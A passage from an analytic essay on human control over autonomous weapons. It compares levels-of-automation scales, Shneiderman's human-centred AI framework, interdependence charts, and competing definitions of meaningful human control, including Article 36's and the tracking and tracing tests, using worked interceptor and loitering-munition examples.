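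Bradshaw and colleagues' most useful argument for weapons is that autonomy isn't a single quantity. The word can mean self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, or self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A land mine is extremely self-directed, but it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. Bradshaw and colleagues call this kind of mismatch over-trust. Their example of the opposite is NASA's early Mars rovers, which engineers directed in detail because a mistake would have been so serious, leaving some of the rovers' abilities unused. A single scale of autonomy gives a middling score to both a capable machine under tight control and an incapable one under loose control, although only the second arrangement is reckless.

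They also object that it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is the higher level, and that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent. In their view, levels encourage designers to think that people and machines take turns, when they often work at the same time, and that a task can be handed to a machine without changing anything else. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, found this last assumption behind claims that automation reduces the need for staff and training. When a machine takes over a task, its operator has to monitor it, which is a new task.

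### Charting who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the "seven myths" article, developed a method called interdependence analysis, which he and his colleagues set out in *Coactive Design* (2014). Designers break a job into steps and list the abilities that each step requires. For each ability, they ask whether the person or machine doing the work can manage alone, can manage but not reliably, can only contribute, or can't do it at all. They also ask whether the other party could help, and whether that help is essential or would make the work faster or more reliable. From the answers, designers work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

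Part of such a chart for an imaginary loitering munition might look like this:

| Ability required | Munition | Operator | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find vehicles in an area | Can do it, but misses some | May know where to look | A way to direct the search |
| Tell a military truck from a civilian one | Can do it, with errors | Can catch errors | A clear picture and time to study it |
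| Know where friendly troops are | Can't | Must supply this | An up-to-date map beside the picture |
| Judge whether civilian harm would be excessive | Can't | Must do this | A view of the surroundings |
| Steer the dive | Can do it reliably | Can only stop it | A working abort command |

The chart's right-hand column adds information that a level of automation leaves out. At "Level 5", the operator approves each attack, but the chart shows that this approval means little if the operator has no map. An army could build everything in that column and still choose either to require the operator's consent for each attack or to let the weapon attack unless the operator objects, so it also needs something like Sheridan's distinction between the two. The method gives no overall score either, which makes it hard to use in a regulation that must cover many different weapons.

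### Do levels predict anything?

Mica Endsley and David Kaber, engineers who study how people work with machines, have defended levels of automation as a guide to design. In 1999 they published an experiment using their own ten-level scale, in which people and computers shared four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Automating the last function helped most in normal operation, but when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Designers who know about this trade-off can consider it when choosing a level.

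*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. In Endsley's model, the level of automation is one of several design choices that affect this, along with how the machine presents information. This position is more modest than the one the Defense Science Board criticized, because it doesn't require a whole vehicle to have a level or treat higher levels as progress.

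Kaber reopened the dispute in a journal's special issue on the subject. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for an outcome. Kaber conceded that experiments had produced inconsistent results, but he still found levels useful. He wanted researchers to make them more detailed and was reluctant to discard them before anyone had a replacement. Wickens (2017), who co-wrote the four-stage model, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that a model of the trade-offs could address some of Kaber's concerns.

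Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were ready to abandon levels of automation. They mainly criticised a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who had combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. To those four, Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. As automation rose, routine performance improved in one of the five studies, fell in another and showed no relation to automation in the other three. The nuclear operators' situation awareness increased greatly with automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

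Five studies can't show that levels of automation have no effect. Some may have been too small to detect one, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the ranking method they borrowed from Onnasch and colleagues. But anyone who uses levels to predict how trained crews will perform needs to show that the predictions hold, and there is little evidence that they do. Two of the five studies concerned uncrewed aircraft. In one, which used the same kind of routing task that Ruff and Calhoun describe, more automation was associated with worse performance. In the other, the level of automation made no difference.

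Practical experience also counts against rigid scales. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had first given their pilots strict definitions of levels. Several dropped them because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in combinations that cannot be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber had pointed out that there was no replacement for levels. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that this is no reason to keep a theory that predicts badly, and that keeping it discourages people from looking for a better one.

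Their argument is strongest against using levels to predict human performance. It is much weaker against Sharkey's scale or PACT, which specify who must authorise an action. A weapon's design determines whether it waits for approval, and a rule can require it to wait even if nobody can predict exactly how well the operator will judge.

Scales of automation have survived criticism. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon official's briefing, repeated the Defense Science Board's advice to adopt its three-part framework. But *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, called for a new framework of autonomy levels for uncrewed aircraft, arguing that ALFUS did not specifically address aircraft. It separated the functions an aircraft needs to fly by itself from those it needs for its mission. Carmakers also still describe driving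 automation with six levels, from 0 to 5. *Principles into Practice*, British guidance on military ethics, warns however that human involvement can change during an operation, which makes rigid classifications less useful. It says people who use the phrase "in the loop" should specify which loop they mean.

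## Shneiderman's framework and where it places weapons

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate quantities and argues that a good design can have a lot of both. On Sheridan's scale, by contrast, and on most of the scales that engineers derived from it, the computer does more and the person does less as the numbers rise. This implies that a designer must give up some human control to get more automation.

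In *Human-Centered AI*, the slides for a talk to military researchers, Shneiderman (2021) recalls that the 1986 edition of his textbook on interface design treated automation and human control as a trade-off to be balanced. By the 2016 edition, the aim was to ensure human control while increasing automation.

Shneiderman's criticism of the earlier work is partly unfair. He writes that the levels and the four stages imply that full automation is the goal, but Parasuraman and colleagues advised that for high-risk decisions the computer should do no more than suggest an option. Engineers did often read the levels as steps towards full automation, though, as the Defense Science Board complained. The carmakers' six levels of driving automation, which Shneiderman also criticises, are easy to read the same way.

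### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman draws a square in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. His examples fall into four quadrants:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycles, pianos, baking | Digital cameras, lifts |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, defensive weapons |

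The camera in a phone is Shneiderman's clearest example of high automation with high control. The phone sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The user previews the picture, chooses when to take it, and can touch the screen to correct the focus if the phone has set it on a bush instead of the person behind it.

Not every task belongs in the upper right quadrant. People ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves, so automation would defeat the purpose. The lower right quadrant contains tasks that leave no time for a person to act, and tasks so predictable that nobody needs to supervise them, such as changing gear in a car. A complex task can move towards computer control as its surroundings become more standard, as happened with lifts, which run in uniform shafts. Surroundings are less likely to become standard in war, because there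 is an enemy.

Shneiderman also marks two danger zones at the edges of the square. The one on the far right is excessive automation. His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. The designers believed the software couldn't fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. He also counts the Patriot system's downing of two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War as a disaster of excessive autonomy.

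Excessive human control lies along the top edge, where people can make deadly mistakes that a simple device could prevent. On a jet, for example, reversing the engines' thrust in the air would be disastrous, so an interlock allows it only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. An air-defence battery could have a similar interlock that blocks a launch at any aircraft whose electronic reply identifies it as friendly.

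Shneiderman wants systems that are "reliable, safe and trustworthy", which requires more than a good control panel. In his framework, good engineering makes a system reliable through testing and records of its failures. An organisation makes it safe by looking for problems and reporting them openly, and independent oversight makes it trustworthy.

### Actions that an operator can undo

For the control panel itself, Shneiderman lists six principles. He illustrates them with everyday devices such as lifts. The table adapts his lift example and adds an imaginary armed drone:

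| Principle | In a lift | In an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent controls for forming, expressing and revising an intention | The same buttons on every floor | The same steps for choosing, changing or cancelling any target |
| A continuous display of the things that matter | The lift's current floor | A live picture of the target and its surroundings, while the radio link lasts |
| Quick, small, reversible actions | Pressing a different button | Possible only before the strike |
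| Feedback on each action | The button lights up | A signal that the drone has received the order |
| Progress indicators | The floor numbers change | The time left until impact |
| Reports on completion | A tone sounds and the door opens | A second aircraft's camera, if the drone destroys itself |

A weapon can meet most of these at least some of the time, but a strike is irreversible. Shneiderman recognises that mistakes in military systems may be irreversible, as they may be in cars and pacemakers. By contrast, he says, when trading programs crash a stock market in a few minutes, good records often let the market's managers repair the damage.

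The principle can still apply to the steps before a strike. An operator can select a target and deselect it, or launch a drone and call it back. Designers need to establish when the operator can last stop the strike. If a drone accepts no commands during a ten-second dive, the attack becomes irreversible ten seconds before the explosion, and the operator cannot stop it if a child runs into view.

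### Airbags, land mines and tele-bots

Shneiderman puts defensive weapons in the same quadrant as airbags because neither leaves time for a person to intervene. The comparison is sound about time, but a weapon has a harder identification task. It has to tell an enemy missile from a friendly jet or an airliner, and the enemy may be trying to deceive it, while an airbag only has to detect a collision and nobody is trying to fool it. Shneiderman requires extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in large-scale use for anything in this quadrant. Monitoring provides less evidence about weapons than about airbags, because car collisions happen regularly but weapons are used against real targets only in war.

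Shneiderman (2021) took a firmer line a year later in *Human Centered AI*, an essay partly for policymakers. He writes that "no weapons systems should be fully autonomous", even when the case for autonomy in defence is strong, and calls responsibility within a chain of command a core military value. This is consistent with the 2020 paper only if a defensive weapon can fire by itself without being fully autonomous, presumably because somebody switches it on, sets its limits and takes responsibility for it. He doesn't specify how much of this human involvement is enough.

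Land mines are in the lower left quadrant, a useful reminder that limiting automation doesn't secure human control.

The radar-hunting Harpy has high automation and almost no human control after launch, which puts it in the same quadrant as defensive weapons. But it can search for hours, so a lack of time can't justify leaving the operator out. Shneiderman's reasoning suggests that its users would need another justification, such as enemy jamming that makes a radio link impossible.

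Shneiderman is more comfortable with drones that have pilots. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book on human-centred AI, he calls drones "tele-bots", his word for remotely operated devices that combine a great deal of automation with a responsible human operator. A drone that holds its altitude, follows a route or returns to its take-off point by itself is still a tele-bot if an operator directs it. The Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon guides from a console, are also tele-bots. The idea is close to Sheridan's undersea teleoperators. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), from the American society for human factors researchers, makes the same connection and warmly supports the framework, though it suggests the book could have cited more of the field's recent research.

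Responsibility is central to the term "tele-bot". Shneiderman argues that computers are never legally or morally liable, so a person must be. He approves of the US Air Force's move from calling its aircraft "unmanned" to calling them "remotely piloted", because the new name makes clear who is responsible. He adds that pilots who operate armed drones from Nevada suffer psychological trauma like that of pilots who fly in war zones. This account fits a Reaper but not a drone that chooses its own targets. Calling such a drone a tele-bot would name a person as its operator even though that person doesn't choose the targets.

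Shneiderman presented these ideas at a National Academy of Sciences workshop for the Air Force Research Laboratory on 28 July 2021. On one slide he quoted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which already required controls that trained operators readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are similar to his own interface principles. Most of his examples were civilian, such as coffee makers and pacemakers. On his last slide, he proposed using AI to help peacemakers with negotiation and conflict resolution, and noted that a US national commission on AI had used "win" 35 times.

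Few other writers have applied the framework to weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, connect human-centred AI with meaningful human control. They would let a computer decide alone only in low-risk work such as data entry. In high-risk work, including the use of autonomous weapons, they want AI to support people, who make the final decision. Shneiderman's framework also offers a way to compare weapon designs, which this rule about who decides does not.

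### Four designs for a base-defence interceptor

Shneiderman compares designs for a device that gives morphine to patients in pain. The simplest is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount. A more automated version sets the dose using the time of day and body sensors, but the sensors can't measure the patient's pain. A third lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with an interlock that typically blocks another dose for six to ten minutes. The fourth keeps the trigger, uses data about the patient and the disease to set a safe dose, and provides an explanation of the limit. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps and study their records.

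The same method works for a weapon. Suppose a military base has small interceptors that destroy attacking drones by ramming them. Four imaginary designs correspond to the four pumps:

| Design | Automation | Human control | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip-wire | Low | Low | Launches along a fixed line when anything breaks a light beam |
| Automatic | High | Low | Finds, identifies and attacks drones by itself; the crew can only switch it on or off |
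| Hand-flown | Low | High | The operator finds a drone on radar, launches, and steers by camera; an interlock keeps the interceptor out of the rescue helicopter's route |
| Supervised | High | High | Finds and identifies drones and proposes an attack; after the operator approves, it steers itself, and the operator can call it off until two seconds before impact |

The trip-wire interceptor can't tell a drone from a bird. The automatic one is fast, but nobody checks its identifications. A person makes every choice with the hand-flown interceptor, but steering into a small, fast drone by camera is hard, so the operator may choose the right target and still miss it. The supervised interceptor automates the steering and leaves the decision to the operator. This makes the operator better able to achieve the result they intend, which is the best argument for treating automation and control as compatible.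 Like the fourth pump, it would also send its records to a control centre, where staff could look for repeated errors.

The result depends on the attack as well as the design. Suppose the attacking drones fly at 50 metres per second and the radar detects them 5 kilometres away. They will arrive in 100 seconds. If an interceptor has to launch at least 40 seconds before they arrive, the operator has 60 seconds to make decisions, which is enough to check four drones at 15 seconds each.

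If six drones arrive together, the operator can't check two of them in time. The base can let those two through, or let the software attack them without approval. In the second case, the supervised interceptor operates like the automatic one for two of its six targets, although its design hasn't changed. A radar that detected the drones at 8 kilometres would leave 120 seconds for decisions, enough to check eight. Adding a second operator would also allow eight checks. Approving all six as a group would save time too, but the operator might then overlook a friendly aircraft among them.

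### Automated landing

Remotely piloted aircraft offer some evidence that automating a task can help the people in charge. Mary Cummings, whose missile experiment Sharkey relied on, sat beside drone crews as a doctoral student to study how to improve remote supervision. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reports her lessons from military drones for remotely supervised cars. Signal delays made direct control difficult, and confusing controls caused many crashes. In one case, the operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. An aircraft that can land itself also has a way to recover if it loses contact.

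Landing by hand is especially sensitive to delay, and the US Air Force and Army dealt with this differently. According to GCN (2009), an Air Force crew at Kandahar in Afghanistan launched each Predator and handed control to pilots in Nevada via satellite link, then took control back via a local radio link to land it. The Army controlled its aircraft from within the region and used automated take-off and landing.

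John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of purchasing, thought the Army had chosen better than the Air Force. He blamed unnecessary and costly crashes on the Air Force's insistence on using fully qualified pilots without automated landing (The Register, 2009). The Army's operators had less training but a better record. News outlets reported his figures differently, and his spokesman then corrected them. According to the correction, quoted by DIY Drones, the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in serious accidents. Human error caused 36% of those accidents, and about 15% "of the total" happened during landing. That is about ten aircraft if the total means the 65 losses, or about 29 if it means all 195.

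The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automated landing, because the two services flew different aircraft in different ways. Air & Space Forces Magazine replied that no suitable system was available for the Predator, since the one on the larger Global Hawk weighed too much. It also said the Air Force had already greatly reduced accidents by stationing landing crews near the runways, which cut the signal delay. That improved human control without adding automation. Later experience was mixed too. Army Times reports that serious accidents with the Army's Gray Eagle rose to 15 in 2016, and that engine problems, which automated landing doesn't prevent, appeared to explain at least 11 of 35 such accidents.

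Automated landing is still a good example of what Shneiderman wants. The pilot gives up a task that signal delay makes difficult, but continues to decide where the aircraft goes and whether it fires.

### Are automation and control really separate?

Even in this example, the pilot has less control over the landing. Automation and control can vary independently only in a device that performs several tasks, because its designer can automate some and leave others to a person. Giving a computer a single decision, such as whether to attack a particular vehicle, by definition takes that decision away from the operator. Sheridan's scale describes single decisions and Shneiderman's square describes whole devices, so they conflict less than Shneiderman suggests. A phone camera belongs in the upper right quadrant because it automates the focus and leaves the choice of picture to the user. A weapon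 that steers itself to a target its operator has chosen is similar, but one that chooses the target itself is more like a camera that decides what to photograph.

Time pressure makes it harder to combine high human control with high automation. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds. If the operator takes 15 seconds to check it, an interceptor has only about two seconds to reach it. No improvement to the display will solve this, and Shneiderman concedes this by putting defensive weapons in the lower right quadrant.

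One reply is that people can exercise control earlier. The crew could authorise the interceptor in advance to attack anything as fast as a missile, and require human approval for anything slower. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, makes a similar argument about military AI without drawing on Shneiderman. He separates "mission autonomy", the decisions people make before launch about a weapon's task and limits, from "platform autonomy", what the weapon then does within those limits. He thinks a weapon can have a good deal of platform autonomy while people keep mission autonomy. He adds that requiring approval from an operator who is tired, overloaded and short of time falls well short of meaningful human control.

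This reply works best when little can change between the decision and the strike. A rule about fast objects will probably still be right a few seconds after the crew apply it, but a rule about which vehicles to attack in an area may be wrong two hours later, because a bus may have stopped beside the tanks.

### Measuring control

The vertical axis has no unit. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and automation as an important research topic, so for now a device's position on the square is a matter of judgement. For example, a manufacturer could argue that the automatic interceptor belongs in the upper right quadrant because it has an off switch.

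There is also no agreement on the wider idea of human-centred AI. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, reviewed 81 definitions and found no consensus on what makes a system human-centred. Pyae then asked 120 AI practitioners to rate the importance of 26 attributes on a seven-point scale. Human control averaged 5.38, below human values, trust and ease of use, and its ratings varied more than those of most other attributes. The practitioners worked on AI in general rather than on weapons, but people like them would have to put the framework into practice.

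The lack of a unit matters less when a buyer is comparing designs for the same job. The supervised interceptor, for example, clearly gives its operator more control than the automatic one. A buyer could also record things that directly affect control, such as how many targets the operator checks before an attack and how late the operator can call it off. In the example above, the operator checks every target when four drones attack, but only two-thirds of them when six do. These figures wouldn't show how well the operator understands the system, so they would only be a minimum requirement.

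### The people a weapon is aimed at

Shneiderman advises policymakers to "start with the users". According to *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the first question to ask about a system is how useful and interpretable it is for them. That makes sense for a camera, but the people a weapon affects most are those it strikes and those nearby, rather than the operator who uses it.

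Other devices also affect people who aren't using them. A patient doesn't control the da Vinci surgical robot, but the surgeon is trying to help the patient, so giving the surgeon better control usually benefits both. An operator attacking an enemy and the target don't share a goal in this way. Better control could help a careful operator avoid a family near a military truck, but it could also help a brutal operator hit them.

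As part of the framework, Shneiderman hopes for technology that respects human rights, justice and dignity, and wants activity logs in machines "from the hospital to the battlefield" so that investigators can review failures. But neither axis measures whether an attack is lawful or spares bystanders. A weapon could be in the upper right quadrant while its operator deliberately attacks civilians. High human control makes it easier to carry out a good decision and to hold somebody responsible for a bad one. Limits on what the operator may decide have to come from elsewhere, chiefly the law.

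### Tool or teammate

Many researchers, particularly in the military, describe AI systems as members of a team. The workshop that Shneiderman addressed in 2021 had "Human-AI Teaming" in its title. He thinks comparing AI systems to teammates leads to bad designs, and he rejects the view of computers as "co-active partners" that he finds in the work of Johnson and colleagues.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the disagreement to two pioneers of computing. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider imagined people working with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities complemented their own. Two years later Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to increase what a person could do, with the person directing them. Shneiderman sides with Engelbart and calls the devices he favours "supertools".

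Shneiderman argues that soldiers who think of a machine as a teammate may expect it to carry some of the blame, which it can't do. He also argues that imitating people wastes what computers do well. He describes a rescue robot that sent its operator written messages about what it was "seeing", when a photograph would have given more information faster. The same mistake would be serious in a weapon, because an operator who reads only the software's conclusion, "enemy truck", can't see the red cross on the roof that a picture might show.

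Defenders of teaming reply that modern AI does more than a tool. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, points out that it can adapt, start actions and respond to what people do. Xu describes its role as "tool + collaborator", but accepts the worry about losing control and insists that people must keep the leading role and the final authority. Schraagen calls teaming an essential part of responsible military AI because it combines human inventiveness with a machine's speed of analysis.

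Under that condition, the two sides agree on much of the design. Both want the operator to know what the machine is doing and to be able to overrule it. Johnson's charts of which party depends on the other help with this, whether or not anyone calls the machine a partner. Tong reports that people and AI working together tend to do worse than AI alone at judgements and decisions, though they do better at creating content. This evidence doesn't settle whether the machine should be treated as a tool or a teammate, because people can follow bad advice or ignore good advice from one as easily as from the other.

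The choice of word may matter more after a mistake. Schraagen describes research on how an artificial teammate can regain a person's trust after it fails. In one experiment, an apology worked best when it expressed regret and gave information about what had happened. Such an apology could be harmful in a weapon if it restored the operator's trust while the fault remained. An operator whose interceptor has attacked a friendly aircraft needs to know what the software mistook the aircraft for and whether it is likely to repeat the mistake.

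## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister assured Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and had said this would be legal if the aircraft could apply the law of war properly. Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. The British campaign group Article 36 replied in April with *Killer Robots* (2013), which asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

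The phrase "meaningful human control" was in use before philosophers developed the idea. Heather Roff, a researcher who worked on it with Article 36, credits the phrase to the group's head, Richard Moyes, in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She writes that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring governments to the negotiating table. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reports that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". The phrase spread quickly, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons.

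According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, states agree only that, on human control, people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36 set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

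The requirements apply to each attack. One attack can include several targets, but Article 36 says control is no longer meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Setting the limits of a mission isn't enough either, because somebody would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

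These requirements rest on the view that a person must apply the legal limit on civilian harm. Commanders may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula fixes the point at which harm becomes excessive. The advocacy group Article 36 argues that deciding whether harm is excessive is a moral judgement rather than a technical problem, so better software wouldn't remove the need for a person to make it.

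Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* objects that if a person must take a positive action to authorise each attack, an army loses one of the main benefits of autonomy, which is to take slow and fallible human decisions out of targeting. That loss is real, but avoiding it is worthwhile only if the machine's decisions are at least as good as the person's.

Roff thinks much of the debate has misunderstood meaningful human control. Nobody has ever had complete physical control over a weapon. An archer, for example, can't steer an arrow after releasing it. In Roff's account, meaningful human control consists of rules and processes that people set up before, during and after a war. This fits Moyes's interest in limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. But the 2013 paper also requires somebody to start each attack, and an army could have excellent rules without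 meeting that requirement.

### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from the way armed forces already use weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, propose three elements:

- Operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon.
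- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that what they are doing is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

To explain the first element, they describe a person who sits in a room and, whenever a light bulb comes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. The person fires every shot without knowing the target or the reason, so the control is not meaningful. An operator who approves a computer's proposals without looking at them is in much the same position.

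An operator can meet the second element without seeing the target. A fighter pilot attacking beyond visual range, for example, can combine sensor data with other knowledge to judge whether the attack is lawful. The third element responds to the fear that a defective autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it, whereas a soldier with a defective rifle may miss.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey co-founded, had proposed a stricter standard in 2014. It was close to Sharkey's conditions for an ideal attack, and included full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody who fired a catapult had full awareness of the target area, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. This is a good argument against applying the standard to every weapon, but a weaker one against applying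 it to a munition that searches for hours. A rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed it, and little can change before it lands.

Taking accepted practice as the test also makes it hard to criticise that practice. Horowitz and Scharre count a defensive missile battery as under meaningful control because people set its rules of engagement, switch it on and supervise it. Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that crews can do all this with little understanding of what the system is doing. But such a crew would fail the third element of the definition, so the definition is stricter than it looks from the examples. CNAS (2015) told delegates at the UN that its points described how people control existing weapons, and that it was not recommending that states adopt the concept.

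Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or a way of meeting existing ones. If it is new, a weapon that complied with every current rule of war could still be illegal.

### Control shared across an organisation

Most of these accounts focus on the operator and the moment of firing. Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on conversations with more than 50 people involved in military targeting, thinks this is a mistake. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an ordinary air strike. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain.

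Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to aim at, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended choice of bombs, and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound. Clouds hide it, so the pilot typically doesn't try to confirm it by sight. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission in flight. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is legal.

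Taken alone, the pilot's part is uncomfortably close to pressing a button when a bulb lights up, yet this is routine practice with crewed aircraft. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed. Some people set the objectives, others approve targets, estimate civilian harm or choose the weapons, and the pilot carries out only the last step. It is therefore better to ask whether the whole organisation controls the important decisions. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, also from 2018, Ekelhof argues that any account of meaningful human control should begin with how armed forces choose and attack targets.

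Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that a weapon that picks its own targets may be lawful in many situations if the state follows targeting steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapon.

Ekelhof's example doesn't extend to munitions like the Harpy, because the planners in it chose a particular compound and every later step carried out their choice. When a Harpy is used, nobody in the organisation chooses the particular target. Sharing control among many people also creates a risk that each will assume somebody else has made the important check.

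### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a test that can be applied to a whole organisation and its machines. They credit the principle of meaningful human control to Article 36, and they start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for what they do. On this theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. People under the influence of a powerful drug may fail the first condition because they would act the same way whatever reasons they had to stop. People who have been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fail the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

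Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one decision-making process and adapt both conditions to that process.

The first is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A good result isn't enough, because the system must also have behaved differently if the facts had been different. They take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an army has a method for checking whether there are children near a target. It tracks that fact if two statements are true:

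- If children were there, the method would report them.
- If no children were there, the method would not report any.

The report must then be able to change the attack. If the presence of children would give the commander a reason to call off the attack, it has to stop. This doesn't have to work perfectly, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

A program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did well, but researchers found that it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise do well in tests by responding to something that only happens to accompany enemy vehicles.

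The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The decision that makes someone responsible can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

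The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition. This condition is more demanding than finding somebody to blame, because it is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

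### Two weapons and one commander

The F-16 strike passes the tracing test if the commander who approved it knew that the bombs would hit the coordinates regardless of what was there, and accepted responsibility for that. Tracking depends on when the facts change. Suppose the same commander also sends a loitering munition to search an area for an enemy radar. Like the Harpy, it detects only radar signals.

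| What changes | Bombs aimed at the compound | Munition searching for a radar |
|---|---|---|
| The day before, staff learn that civilians are sheltering at the planned target or in part of the search area | The planners cancel the strike | The planners exclude that part of the area |
| Ten minutes before the attack, a bus stops beside the target | The pilot can't see it through the cloud, and releases the bombs unless somebody else sees it and calls | The munition can't detect the bus, and dives |
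| During the mission, the target moves next to a hospital | This can't happen, because the compound is fixed | The munition follows the signal to the hospital |

Planning makes both attacks responsive to what people learn in advance. Neither weapon responds to the bus, so the F-16 strike doesn't track perfectly either. The munition tracks less well because its target can move and because it may still be searching two hours after anyone last checked the area.

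The commander could improve tracking without improving the munition. A second aircraft with a camera could watch the area, if somebody could still call off the attack. The commander could also shorten the search or choose an area with no civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, giving cars and cyclists separate lanes can keep the car under meaningful human control. The same munition could therefore pass the test over open sea but fail it over a town.

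Tracing requires the commander to know that the munition ignores everything except the signal. That is fairly simple, but a commander would have to know much more about a more complex weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using one. Saxon's list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether it needs closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well trained its operators are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this at present just because official procedures tell them to. They agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person at the moment of attack, but not that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons.

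The tracking condition also has a weakness if the commander doesn't care about the hospital, because the munition then does exactly what the commander wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a deliberate and unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control, and that the commander would clearly be guilty. But their definition refers to the "relevant" reasons, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* points out that it is ambiguous which reasons count. The munition fails the condition if they include the reasons behind the law of war, but passes if they are only the commander's own. Including the law's reasons is more useful for deciding which weapons to allow, because a weapon shouldn't pass more easily when its user is callous.

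### What the official phrases permit

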